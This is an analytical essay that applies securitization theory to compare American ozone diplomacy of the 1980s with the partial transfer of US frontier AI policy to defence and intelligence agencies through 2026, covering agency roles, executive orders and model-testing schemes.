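# Securitization of AI compared with the environmental framing of ozone depletion

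## What securitization means, with both cases in outline

Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, many of whom worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and other scholars have since applied it to migration, disease, climate change and the war on terrorism.

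The theory helps compare two technologies that governments have handled very differently. In the 1970s and 1980s, environment agencies and diplomats dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone, and negotiated a treaty that phased them out. In the United States, policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has moved towards defence and intelligence agencies. People disagree about whether this shift makes the technology easier or harder to hold back.

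### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver proposed treating security as a speech act rather than an objective condition. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. When officials call a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. The analyst studies what this claim does, whether or not the danger is real.

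In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's account, a securitizing actor, usually a government or someone who speaks for it, claims that a referent object faces an existential threat. The referent object is whatever the actor presents as threatened and in need of protection, such as a state or humanity. The actor makes this claim to an audience, which can accept or refuse it. The actor wants the audience to consent to extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that the usual rules would not allow.

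"Existential" means more than "serious" here. For Wæver, a security problem is one that can undercut a state's political order and so change the premises for every other question. A security claim takes priority over other issues because a state's policy on schools, for example, no longer matters if the state falls.

According to Stritzel (2007), the school adds three "facilitating conditions" to the theory that make a claim more likely to succeed: the claim follows the usual pattern of security talk (a threat, a point of no return, a way out), the speaker holds a position of authority, and the alleged threat resembles things that people already fear. A general who warns of a missile attack meets all three conditions, but a chemist who warns about spray cans does not meet the third.

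### Why a move is not yet a success

The school places public issues on a scale, and *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) collects its wording. An issue is non-politicized when the state does not deal with it and it is not a matter of public debate. It is politicized when it is part of public policy and requires "government decision and resource allocations", so that it is handled through debate, trade-offs and routine law. It is securitized once it is handled outside those procedures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the same step, in which framing a political issue as an urgent existential threat removes it from open debate and contestation and puts it outside existing norms and procedures.

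An actor's attempt to push an issue up this scale is a securitizing move, and moves often fail. The 1998 book is not entirely consistent about what else securitization requires. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, compares the relevant passages. In one, securitization has three components: existential threats, emergency action, and effects on relations between political units "by breaking free of rules". In another, nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, and it is enough for someone to argue that the threat is existential. Floyd thinks the school has three stages in mind. The speech alone is a move, the issue becomes securitized when a relevant audience accepts the claim, and the securitization "succeeds" only when extraordinary measures follow. So a president could call AI a threat to the nation's survival without persuading anyone, or could persuade Congress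 and still never suspend a rule. A securitization can also "succeed" in this sense even if the measures do not avert the danger.

Elected governments seldom suspend the law outright, so what counts as extraordinary in a democracy needs defining. Floyd counts three things: new laws that govern the emergency, grants of emergency power, and the use of existing security agencies or emergency legislation on an issue they have not dealt with before. The third matters for AI because, by this standard, giving an intelligence service charge of a civilian technology is extraordinary even if Congress passes no new statute.

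In this theory, an environmental issue can also be a security issue. The 1998 book has a chapter on the environment as one of five sectors in which securitization can happen, alongside the military, political, economic and societal sectors. An environment ministry could in principle run a securitized policy. Wæver doubted that it should want to because, given its history, the word "security" makes people think of threats and defence and look to the state to provide the defence, which he wrote is "not always an improvement."

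### Leaving the frame, enlarging it, and talking about risk instead

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of the security frame and back into ordinary politics. The Copenhagen School prefers it as a long-range option. It is awkward to do on purpose, because an official who announces that something is no longer a threat is still talking about threats. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* sorts the case studies into four forms:

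- The wider conflict continues, but governments start to discuss the issue in other terms (stabilization).
- A new threat takes the place of the old one (replacement).
- The parties resolve the original danger, and the issue returns to normal politics (rearticulation).
- The issue drops out of public discussion altogether, and the people at risk lose their hearing (silencing).

According to the same article, securitization lets officials withhold information that the public may need to withdraw its consent. This obstacle is relevant to any technology with classified test results.

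Macrosecuritization is securitization above the level of the state, with a referent object such as humanity. Buzan and Wæver introduced the term in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) to fill a gap left by their theory's focus on what they call the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups deal with one another. They had expected most securitization to happen there, partly because such groups easily treat each other as threats and partly because it is hard to find an audience for a claim on behalf of the whole world. The 2009 article widened the theory, since Wæver had insisted in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state and had called "global security" an unclear term.

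In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Olaf Corry drew a different distinction, between threats and risks, which he developed for climate politics. Risk-based framing presents an issue as a condition that could lead to harm and must be managed, without an adversary or a call for exceptional measures. In the passage that Floyd quotes, Corry describes risks as "conditions of possibility for harm", which lead to permanent programmes that make the referent object less vulnerable and easier to govern. A flood defence agency works this way, since its work is permanent and involves no adversary.

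Floyd rejects the distinction between security and risk because the analyst decides which one officials are "doing", whatever the officials think. This is a fair concern about labels, but talking about security supports different policies from talking about risk, which is reason enough to keep the two apart when asking which policies follow.

The table compares the forms. Its entries for ordinary politics, risk and threat follow a scheme from *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), which adapted it from work on climate policy by Rhinard and colleagues.

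| Form | What it presents as the danger | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Politicization | A problem that government can adjust, with costs and benefits | Debate, trade-offs with other goods, routine law |
| Risk-based framing | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precaution, safety margins, lasting programmes of oversight |
| Securitization | An existential threat to a state or similar group, usually from a hostile outsider | Secrecy, emergency powers, action free of the usual rules |
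| Macrosecuritization | An existential threat to humanity, or to another object larger than a state | Exceptional measures that many states take or accept |
| Desecuritization | Nothing that needs emergency treatment | A return to bargaining and public debate |

### One sentence about AI, reworded

Take a plain statement of fact: "Frontier AI models can find flaws in software." A politician could build any of these on it.

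- **As ordinary policy:** "Frontier AI models can find flaws in software, so Congress should weigh the benefit to firms that repair their code against the cost of testing each model." Strictly, this has no referent object, since nothing's survival is at stake. The nearest thing to one is the welfare of people who make and use software.
- **As a risk:** "Frontier AI models can find flaws in software, which could make hospitals and power grids easier to attack, so developers should test each model before release and operators should keep backups." The referent object is critical infrastructure, and the speaker assumes that good management can protect it.
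- **As a threat:** "China will use frontier AI models to find flaws in our software and shut the country down, so the president must take control of the strongest models now." The referent object is the American state.

The fact is the same in each version. The threat version adds an enemy, a deadline and a demand for unusual power, none of which follows from the fact alone. Replacing "the country" with "humanity" and China with the models themselves turns the sentence into a macrosecuritizing move.

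Real documents divide along similar lines, though less neatly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organizations and the press. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, passages about regulation made up 20.32% of all codings and passages about militarization 1.60%. In a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. A defence commission can be expected to write about defence, so the gap shows little more than that the categories can be used to tell texts apart. Only two of the texts read as ordinary politics, with no security language of either kind. That figure is weak evidence because the search for government reports looked specifically for documents about national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

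Some of their classifications are debatable. They count the 2023 statement of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, as threat-based macrosecuritization because it mentions extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. Yet the statement is a single sentence that also compares AI to pandemics, and it contains no named enemy or request for exceptional power. A reader could as easily classify it as risk-based. They classify the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based because the scientists ask for governance within normal institutions, even though the statements include warnings of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". The classification depends largely on whether the analyst gives more weight to the size of the danger or to the remedy.

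### Security without a speech

So far this section has dealt with what people say. Scholars sometimes called the Paris School think that this misses a lot. They argue that officials also produce security through routine bureaucratic practice, by running databases, checking papers and exchanging files. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews their account at length. Didier Bigo studies police officers, border guards and intelligence officers as a single professional field of "insecurity professionals", with shared interests and shared ways of producing knowledge about threats. Such a field tends to expand into neighbouring areas. In Bigo's example, these professionals grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together and treated them all as security problems, at the expense of other interpretations, such as seeing them in terms of social inequality.

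These practices also do not need a state of emergency. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones where states hold people inside airports. She found that governments often set up these zones through ordinary laws, even though the zones look like an exception to normal legal protection. If she is right, extraordinary measures are a poor test of whether securitization has happened.

A decision about which agency tests an AI model, or who holds the clearance to read the results, can bring AI into the security field without anyone declaring it a security issue. Looking only at presidential speeches would therefore be a mistake.

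### How to tell when an audience has accepted

The main dispute about the theory concerns the audience. A move becomes a securitization when the audience accepts it, but the 1998 book requires only that the argument "gain enough resonance" to serve as a platform for emergency measures. It does not specify how much resonance is enough or how a researcher would detect it. Researchers must first identify which audiences an actor has to persuade, and that question is also unsettled. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* takes it as its main subject.

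Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review proposals for identifying the audience and judging whether it has accepted a threat. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe separates moral support from a formal mandate, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as his case. Tony Blair did not win over the public, but Parliament agreed to the invasion, so whether Britain "accepted" the threat depends on which audience counts. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act, which in this case was Parliament. Another proposal treats a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. Such a change is easy to observe, but policies change by degrees, and consent cannot explain the measures if they are also the evidence for it.

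Floyd would drop the audience altogether. On her test, securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or someone under its instruction then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by that same threat. The threat need not be existential. She objects that the school calls security whatever actors make of it and then lets scholars overrule the actors. The great strength of her test is that a researcher can check all of it against the public record. Its drawback is that a government that acts alone, over everyone's objections, counts as having securitized the issue just as fully as one with the country's support. Salter's test is much stricter, requiring public debate, acceptance of both the claim and the measures, and new executive powers.

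Suppose a president puts an intelligence official in charge of AI policy and cites a foreign threat. This passes Floyd's test on the day of the appointment, but it fails Salter's until there is evidence of acceptance and of some new power. Both answers are defensible, so it makes sense to record the claim, the consent and the measure separately rather than argue over a single verdict.

### The two cases in outline

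The ozone case runs from a scientific paper to a treaty with teeth in sixteen years.

- **1974:** The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argue in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.
- **1977–1978:** The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which later convenes the ozone negotiations, adopts a plan of research. The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays.
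- **1985:** Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which commits them to cooperate but sets no limits. Two months later British scientists report a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.
- **1987:** Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances.
- **1988:** DuPont, the largest producer, says that it will stop making CFCs.
- **1990:** In London, the parties agree to phase CFCs out completely by 2000 and to create a fund for developing countries.

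The AI case is still running, and most of the outline is American.

- **2016:** The Obama White House publishes a report on the future of AI that deals mainly with research, regulation and jobs.
- **2018–2019:** Congress creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. President Trump signs an order on American leadership in AI, with a section on protecting the country's technological advantage.
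- **2022:** The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **2023:** President Biden signs his executive order, and the Commerce Department sets up an AI Safety Institute.
- **2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recount.
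- **2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order. Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February, and in June the American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **2026:** In October the Director of National Intelligence takes charge of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on advanced AI.

What the comparison has to explain is restraint, meaning a limit that a state or company accepts on developing or using a technology it could otherwise exploit. The Montreal Protocol is restraint in this sense. A firm that drops a product because nobody buys it is not showing any. Four views compete over what a security frame does to the prospects for it:

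1. Security framing works against restraint, because it turns the technology into something a country must have before its rivals do.
2. Security agencies bring authority and money that restraint needs, and that environment or commerce departments often lack.
3. The effect depends on whether governments see the threat in the technology or in a rival state, a position that draws on Nathan Sears's research into failed attempts to securitize dangers to humanity.
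4. The frame follows military value. Armies had little reason to compete over CFCs and have a great deal of reason to compete over AI, so on this view the framing is mostly a symptom of how hard restraint was going to be anyway.

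## Which agencies ran ozone policy

Two civilian agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department, ran American policy on ozone. The State Department worked through its bureau for oceans, environment and science. NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) did much of the science, and UNEP convened the international talks. The Defense Department and the National Security Council (NSC) took part but did not lead. The process was still bitter. In the spring of 1987, a few months before governments were due to sign a treaty, the Interior Department and others tried to weaken the American position, and President Reagan had to settle the dispute himself.

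### What each agency brought

EPA had the technical staff. Late in 1986 it finished a five-volume assessment of the risks of ozone depletion, which a panel of outside experts then reviewed. It was also working out what it would cost to use less of the CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers). According to draft Senate testimony from May 1987, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (1987), a folder of White House staff papers, EPA's consultants divided the uses of these chemicals into 81 applications, including egg cartons. They estimated the costs of more than 600 ways to cut emissions, such as recycling the CFC-12 that hospitals used for sterilization. EPA's preliminary view was that industry could cut its use by up to 30% fairly cheaply with existing technology.

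EPA also faced a legal deadline. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the agency, and the settlement required EPA to propose a decision during 1987 on whether the Clean Air Act called for new domestic limits. If the talks failed, EPA might well have to regulate American firms while their foreign competitors carried on as before. State Department officials repeatedly used this argument on colleagues who disliked regulation, because it made a treaty look cheaper.

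The State Department supplied the negotiators. Secretary of State George Shultz named Richard Benedick chief negotiator in the summer of 1986, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Benedick was a deputy assistant secretary in the environment bureau, under Assistant Secretary John Negroponte. Most accounts rely on Benedick's history of the talks, *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), so the official records are a useful check on it.

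NASA and NOAA gave the negotiators evidence that other governments respected. Shultz credited the two agencies' research with much of the growing international agreement about the threat. Robert Watson, a NASA programme manager, was one of the presenters when Cabinet members met on ozone in May 1987.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, more than two years before the Montreal Protocol. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* places the discovery two months after the Protocol, apparently through confusion with the Vienna Convention. But EPA based its case in 1987 on models of slow, worldwide depletion over many decades, not on the hole. Lee Thomas, who headed the agency, planned to tell senators that its risk assessment assumed too little was known about the hole's cause to draw conclusions from it.

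### Permission to negotiate

The State Department's Circular 175 procedure requires American diplomats to get internal approval before they negotiate or sign a treaty. In 1985 the department asked Secretary of State Shultz for authority to sign the Vienna Convention on ozone, and Malone, in *Circular 175*, named State, EPA and NASA as the main agencies involved. NOAA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the White House budget office also cleared the request. The Defense Department is not on the clearance list.

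The approval still came late. Allen Wallis, the under secretary for economic affairs, had questioned whether it was wise to continue with a protocol limiting emissions, given recent scientific evidence. The Vienna conference opened on 18 March, and two days later Shultz's office was still holding the request while it consulted Wallis. Wallis withdrew his objection on 21 March, Shultz approved the request that day, and the conference adopted the convention on 22 March.

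On 28 November 1986, days before talks resumed, Wallis approved the authority to negotiate a protocol. Benedick (1987) attached the request for this authority to a briefing for the deputy secretary of state, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The request set three aims: an early freeze on emissions, scheduled cuts that could reach 95%, and regular reviews of the science that could change the schedule. It described this as an "international risk management strategy" with a margin of safety while research continued. American officials named no enemy and asked for no power that EPA lacked. Their language was close to what Corry means by risk-based framing, and they were using it 25 years before he drew the distinction.

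### UNEP, the Europeans and the Soviet Union

IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* recounts that UNEP decided in 1981 to draft a framework convention. The Vienna conference adopted one in 1985 but could not agree on limits. At the last moment, the United States and its allies introduced a resolution that authorized UNEP to hold a workshop on the science and the costs of controls, and then to reopen negotiations with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. *Ozone Diplomacy*, a 2019 essay that shares its title with Benedick's book, quotes him as saying that European industry opposed the plan and many governments were "at best unenthusiastic."

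Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, took a personal part in the bargaining. After the April 1987 round in Geneva, the State Department sent a message, evidently to Tolba, that credited his leadership with a significant advance and urged him to stay involved. The round produced a draft known as the Chairman's text, which had three steps:

- Countries would freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's entry into force.
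- They would cut by 20% four years after entry into force, automatically.
- They would cut by a further 30%, either after six years if a majority of parties voted for it, or after eight years unless two-thirds voted against it.

UNEP's head asked governments for comments by 19 June. The heads of selected delegations were then to meet informally in Brussels at the end of the month, before the full conference in September. Benedick considered these small meetings crucial. They let the main producers bargain over numbers without a hundred other governments present. According to the political scientist Matthew Paterson, UNEP also fought to keep the UN General Assembly out.

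The European Commission negotiated for the European Community. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1984)549* (1984) records that the member governments authorized it to do so in January 1982. The Commission could not carry out the treaty alone because member states such as Britain kept some of the necessary legal powers, so the United States wanted the Community to join only if at least one member state joined too.

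The Community, Japan and the Soviet Union at first wanted to limit only two chemicals, CFC-11 and CFC-12. By the end of May 1987 the Community had proposed a freeze and an automatic 20% cut, and had agreed to consider the further 30%. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which publishes many of the American documents, gives the Soviet position but does not identify the ministry behind it or the one that led for Britain. The evidence that environment officials ran the issue is therefore much stronger for Washington and UNEP than for London or Moscow.

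### The challenge inside the US government

Opponents began organizing before the Chairman's text existed. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer on a White House fellowship, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He warned that Reagan could end up allied with Germany's Green Party.

By April the dispute extended to the negotiating instructions. In *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Negroponte wrote that officials at the budget office, Commerce and Interior wanted to accept the Community's offer of a 20% cut and drop the deeper cuts. He asked Wallis to telephone those officials' superiors before the Geneva round. State agreed that the Domestic Policy Council, a Cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese, should review the American position, but it wanted its delegation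 free to bargain in the meantime.

The Domestic Policy Council handled the issue, rather than the NSC, because a treaty on CFCs would need domestic regulations to carry it out. This was sensible, but it also let every department with an interest in regulation take part. The council met on 20 May 1987. Its papers, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), include a note in which the White House's Council on Environmental Quality said it was too late to reverse course. The meeting did not resolve the split.

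Interior's best argument was that fairness required Europe and Japan to catch up before anyone scheduled more cuts, since the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and they had done much less. The State Department replied in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* (Negroponte, 1987) that it had already tried this argument. Other governments had rejected it four years earlier, despite the American ban, because Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans did and American factories had made most of the long-lived CFCs already on their way to the stratosphere.

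The Interior Department and the White House science office also questioned the science and the cost to industry. The press reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had recommended hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty. Hodel always denied it, and V&V Reader's *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* finds only weak anecdotal evidence that he said it.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers addressed the argument about cost. Using EPA's risk assessment, it estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. It put the total cost, with future spending discounted, at no more than $13 billion, and the benefits at roughly 100 times the costs. The further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, at a much smaller ratio of benefit to cost. These figures assumed that people would not change their behaviour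 and that cancer treatment would not improve, which critics thought unrealistic. But at a ratio of 100 to 1, the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates were far off. The economists were also hard to dismiss as activists. In their talking points for Reagan, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), they compared environmentalists to "the boy who cried 'wolf'" before explaining why they supported a strong treaty this time.

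On 1 June Shultz wrote to Meese that a few agencies were taking positions that would reopen the whole negotiation. He proposed letting the delegation continue under its existing authority and taking the matter to Reagan if anyone objected strongly. Meese (1987) replied the next day that the council would finish its review first, so that the president could hear from all the interested Cabinet officers. Benedick's book has little on Meese's influence, but the National Security Archive interprets the correspondence as a sign that Meese favoured Hodel's side. Meese did point out that Thomas now had a seat on the council.

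Outside pressure was also building. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50%. Earlier American lobbying had led West Germany and Japan to reconsider their own positions, so both wanted to know whether the United States was changing its mind.

### Reagan's decision

The council met again on 11 June, and met with Reagan on 18 June. He wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had marked his choices on an options memo from the Domestic Policy Council. The memo records which agencies backed each option. The table lists the four questions on which he had to choose between opposing groups of agencies.

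| Question | What Reagan chose | Who supported it | Who wanted something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should the treaty take effect? | When enough producing and consuming countries join, as judged by the US delegation | State, EPA, Defense, Energy, Health | Interior, Commerce, Justice, Council on Environmental Quality, science office: a fixed formula |
| Should the US seek credit for its 1978 aerosol ban? | No | State, EPA, Justice, Health, Energy, Trade Representative | Interior, Council on Environmental Quality, science office: yes |
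| How should the 20% cut happen? | Automatically, unless two-thirds of parties vote to reverse it | EPA, State, Justice, Council on Environmental Quality, Health, Energy, Trade Representative; Commerce and Defense, except for CFC-113 | Interior: only after a majority vote; science office: no scheduled cut |
| How should the further 30% cut happen? | Automatically, unless two-thirds of parties vote to reverse it | EPA, State | Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, Council on Environmental Quality, Trade Representative: only after a majority vote; Commerce, Interior, science office: no scheduled cut |

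In the last row, Reagan sided with two agencies even though nine others wanted something weaker. The voting rule mattered because it determined which side had to gather votes. An automatic cut would go ahead unless its opponents assembled two-thirds of the parties to stop it, so firms could expect it to happen and invest in substitutes. If the cut needed a fresh vote, firms could wait and lobby.

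Whenever State and Interior disagreed, Reagan sided with State. He also approved trade restrictions against countries that stayed out of the agreement, which both departments wanted, so the National Security Archive slightly overstates the case when it describes him as rejecting every option that Interior supported.

Nobody has fully explained what changed Reagan's mind between 18 and 24 June. Benedick credited Shultz's personal intervention. DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) gives economic arguments a significant role. Each man had a stake in his answer, because Benedick worked for Shultz and the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library lists DeCanio's files among those of the Council of Economic Advisers' staff. The National Security Archive adds that congressional hearings on the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened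 the conservatives around Reagan.

The economists' figures explain why Reagan accepted deep cuts better than they explain why he made the second cut automatic, which seems more likely to have been the result of State's lobbying. The economists' memo assumed that the further 30% cut would wait for another scientific and economic review, and six agencies could accept that cut while still insisting on a vote. State had pressed for the automatic rule, and on the evening of 18 June Deputy Secretary John Whitehead sent the White House chief of staff a letter reviewing each option.

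The treaty that governments adopted in September 1987 largely matched the American aims. Thomas kept pushing, and in September 1988 he called for a complete phase-out instead of the Protocol's cut of roughly half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

### Where the security officials stood

Security officials took part in ozone policy even though civilian agencies controlled it. Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft, standing in for the defense secretary, and the NSC's executive secretary attended the May meeting. The main opposition to the treaty came from civilian bodies, above all Interior and the White House science office. NSC staff agreed with Negroponte that the Domestic Policy Council's process was working badly, and in June Benedick counted them as leaning towards the State and EPA position, with Defense as a possible supporter.

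The Pentagon's requests were narrow. It wanted to exempt CFC-113, a solvent it could not replace in some uses, from controls, and the delegation was told to seek a freeze on halons but no cuts, because of their defence uses. Nobody in the delegation was responsible for preserving an American lead in CFCs as a military asset. The negotiators were instructed to cut emissions and protect American industry from unfair competition, and a treaty that bound everyone could do both.

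Parts of the process were secret, however. Reagan's instructions to the delegation were classified, and White House staff wanted the negotiators to report back through classified channels. The administration chose not to publicize his decision. The motive seems to have been to keep a Cabinet dispute out of the newspapers during the talks. Such secrecy is common in diplomacy, so on its own it is weak evidence of securitization, for ozone or for AI.

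## How far AI policy has passed to defence and intelligence agencies

By the end of 2026, only part of American AI policy had moved to the security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified government networks, sets the level of hacking ability at which the government asks to see a new model before release. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House task force on AI. Neither role includes the power to stop a company from building or releasing a model, and civilian departments still do much of the work.

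| Date | Body | Where it sits | Its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Wrote the Obama administration's reports on AI |
| 2018–2021 | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Independent | Advised Congress and the president |
| From 2021 | National AI Initiative Office | White House science office | Coordinates federal research |
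| 2023–2025 | AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department | Tested models by agreement with companies |
| From June 2025 | CAISI | Commerce Department | Tests models, with more weight on security risks |
| From June 2026 | Director of the NSA | Defense Department | Sets the threshold for early government access |
| From October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | White House, under the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates policy and reports to the president |
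| From October 2026 | Super Intelligence Task Force | Justice Department | Coordinates investigations and lawsuits |

The armed forces were involved in AI long before 2016. From the 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the AI research at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The more recent change is in who makes policy for commercial AI.

### A science office and a security commission

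In October 2016 the White House science office published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Cybersecurity and autonomous weapons came at the end of its 23 recommendations, after research, regulation and the workforce.

Two years later Congress used the annual defence bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The commission could recommend policies but not carry them out, and it closed in 2021.

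Another defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021, set up a civilian AI programme. The U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* provides for a coordinating office within the White House science office, a committee of agencies and an outside advisory committee. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members attach unrelated laws to it. The bill that created the AI office also has a section on sustainable chemistry. A policy's inclusion in a defence statute is therefore poor evidence that defence officials control it.

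### Commerce does the testing

President Biden's 2023 executive order assigned tasks to most of the government. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists privacy, discrimination, job disruption, innovation and competition among its subjects. The Commerce Department housed the AI Safety Institute, which tested new models with their developers' consent.

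In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI, and AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies it as applying to government rather than to private companies. The AI Safety Institute remained the companies' main point of contact on voluntary testing, but Biden also told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The NSA's later role grew out of this assignment, so it began under a Democratic president whose officials usually talked about AI in terms of risk.

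The British and American AI safety institutes both changed their names in 2025. In February, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. He gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed its evaluations towards cyber, biological and chemical risks and towards foreign AI systems. In September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

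The British and American institutes both narrowed their work to the dangers that security officials worry about, but neither moved to a security department. Britain's stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one, CAISI, stayed in the Department of Commerce. Only the British institute has "security" in its name. The American name now refers to standards and innovation, which sounds more like trade policy.

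Most of President Trump's AI orders in 2025 had little to do with defence. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) lists orders on AI education, on "woke AI" in government and on exports of American AI. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* adds one that speeds up the building of data centres. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in the technology a national security imperative, but under the plan CAISI would lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, with help from other agencies. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, was the witness at a House Science Committee hearing on the plan in January 2026, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (House Science Committee, 2026).

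### The NSA sets the threshold

The clearest transfer of authority came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It creates a scheme for the models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws in software:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities.
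2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with them to choose those partners.

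The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of the standards institute that houses CAISI. The order does not name CAISI, although the Action Plan had made it the lead evaluator for security risks eleven months earlier. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements with companies, but a military intelligence agency now determines whether a model crosses the cyber threshold, using tests that the public cannot see.

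The order is much weaker as a means of control. Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the scheme authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the final order as an important step. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it with some criticism. The scheme resembled what Anthropic was already doing by choice, which was limiting its Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology firms.

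Civilian officials have a larger role in the rest of the order. The Treasury secretary leads a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and distribute repairs, and the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), officials presented these measures as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI.

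### A new name and a voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's official communications. The new term covers the same technologies. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, describes AI as a source of "limitless opportunities" and does not mention danger. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that a week before signing it, Trump had complained to the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

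Kratsios, the science adviser, was assigned to propose a legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* points out that existing statutes and regulations stay the same unless they are changed separately. The science office also had to pay for publishing the order, whereas the Defense Department, which Trump calls the Department of War, had to pay for publishing the June order on the NSA.

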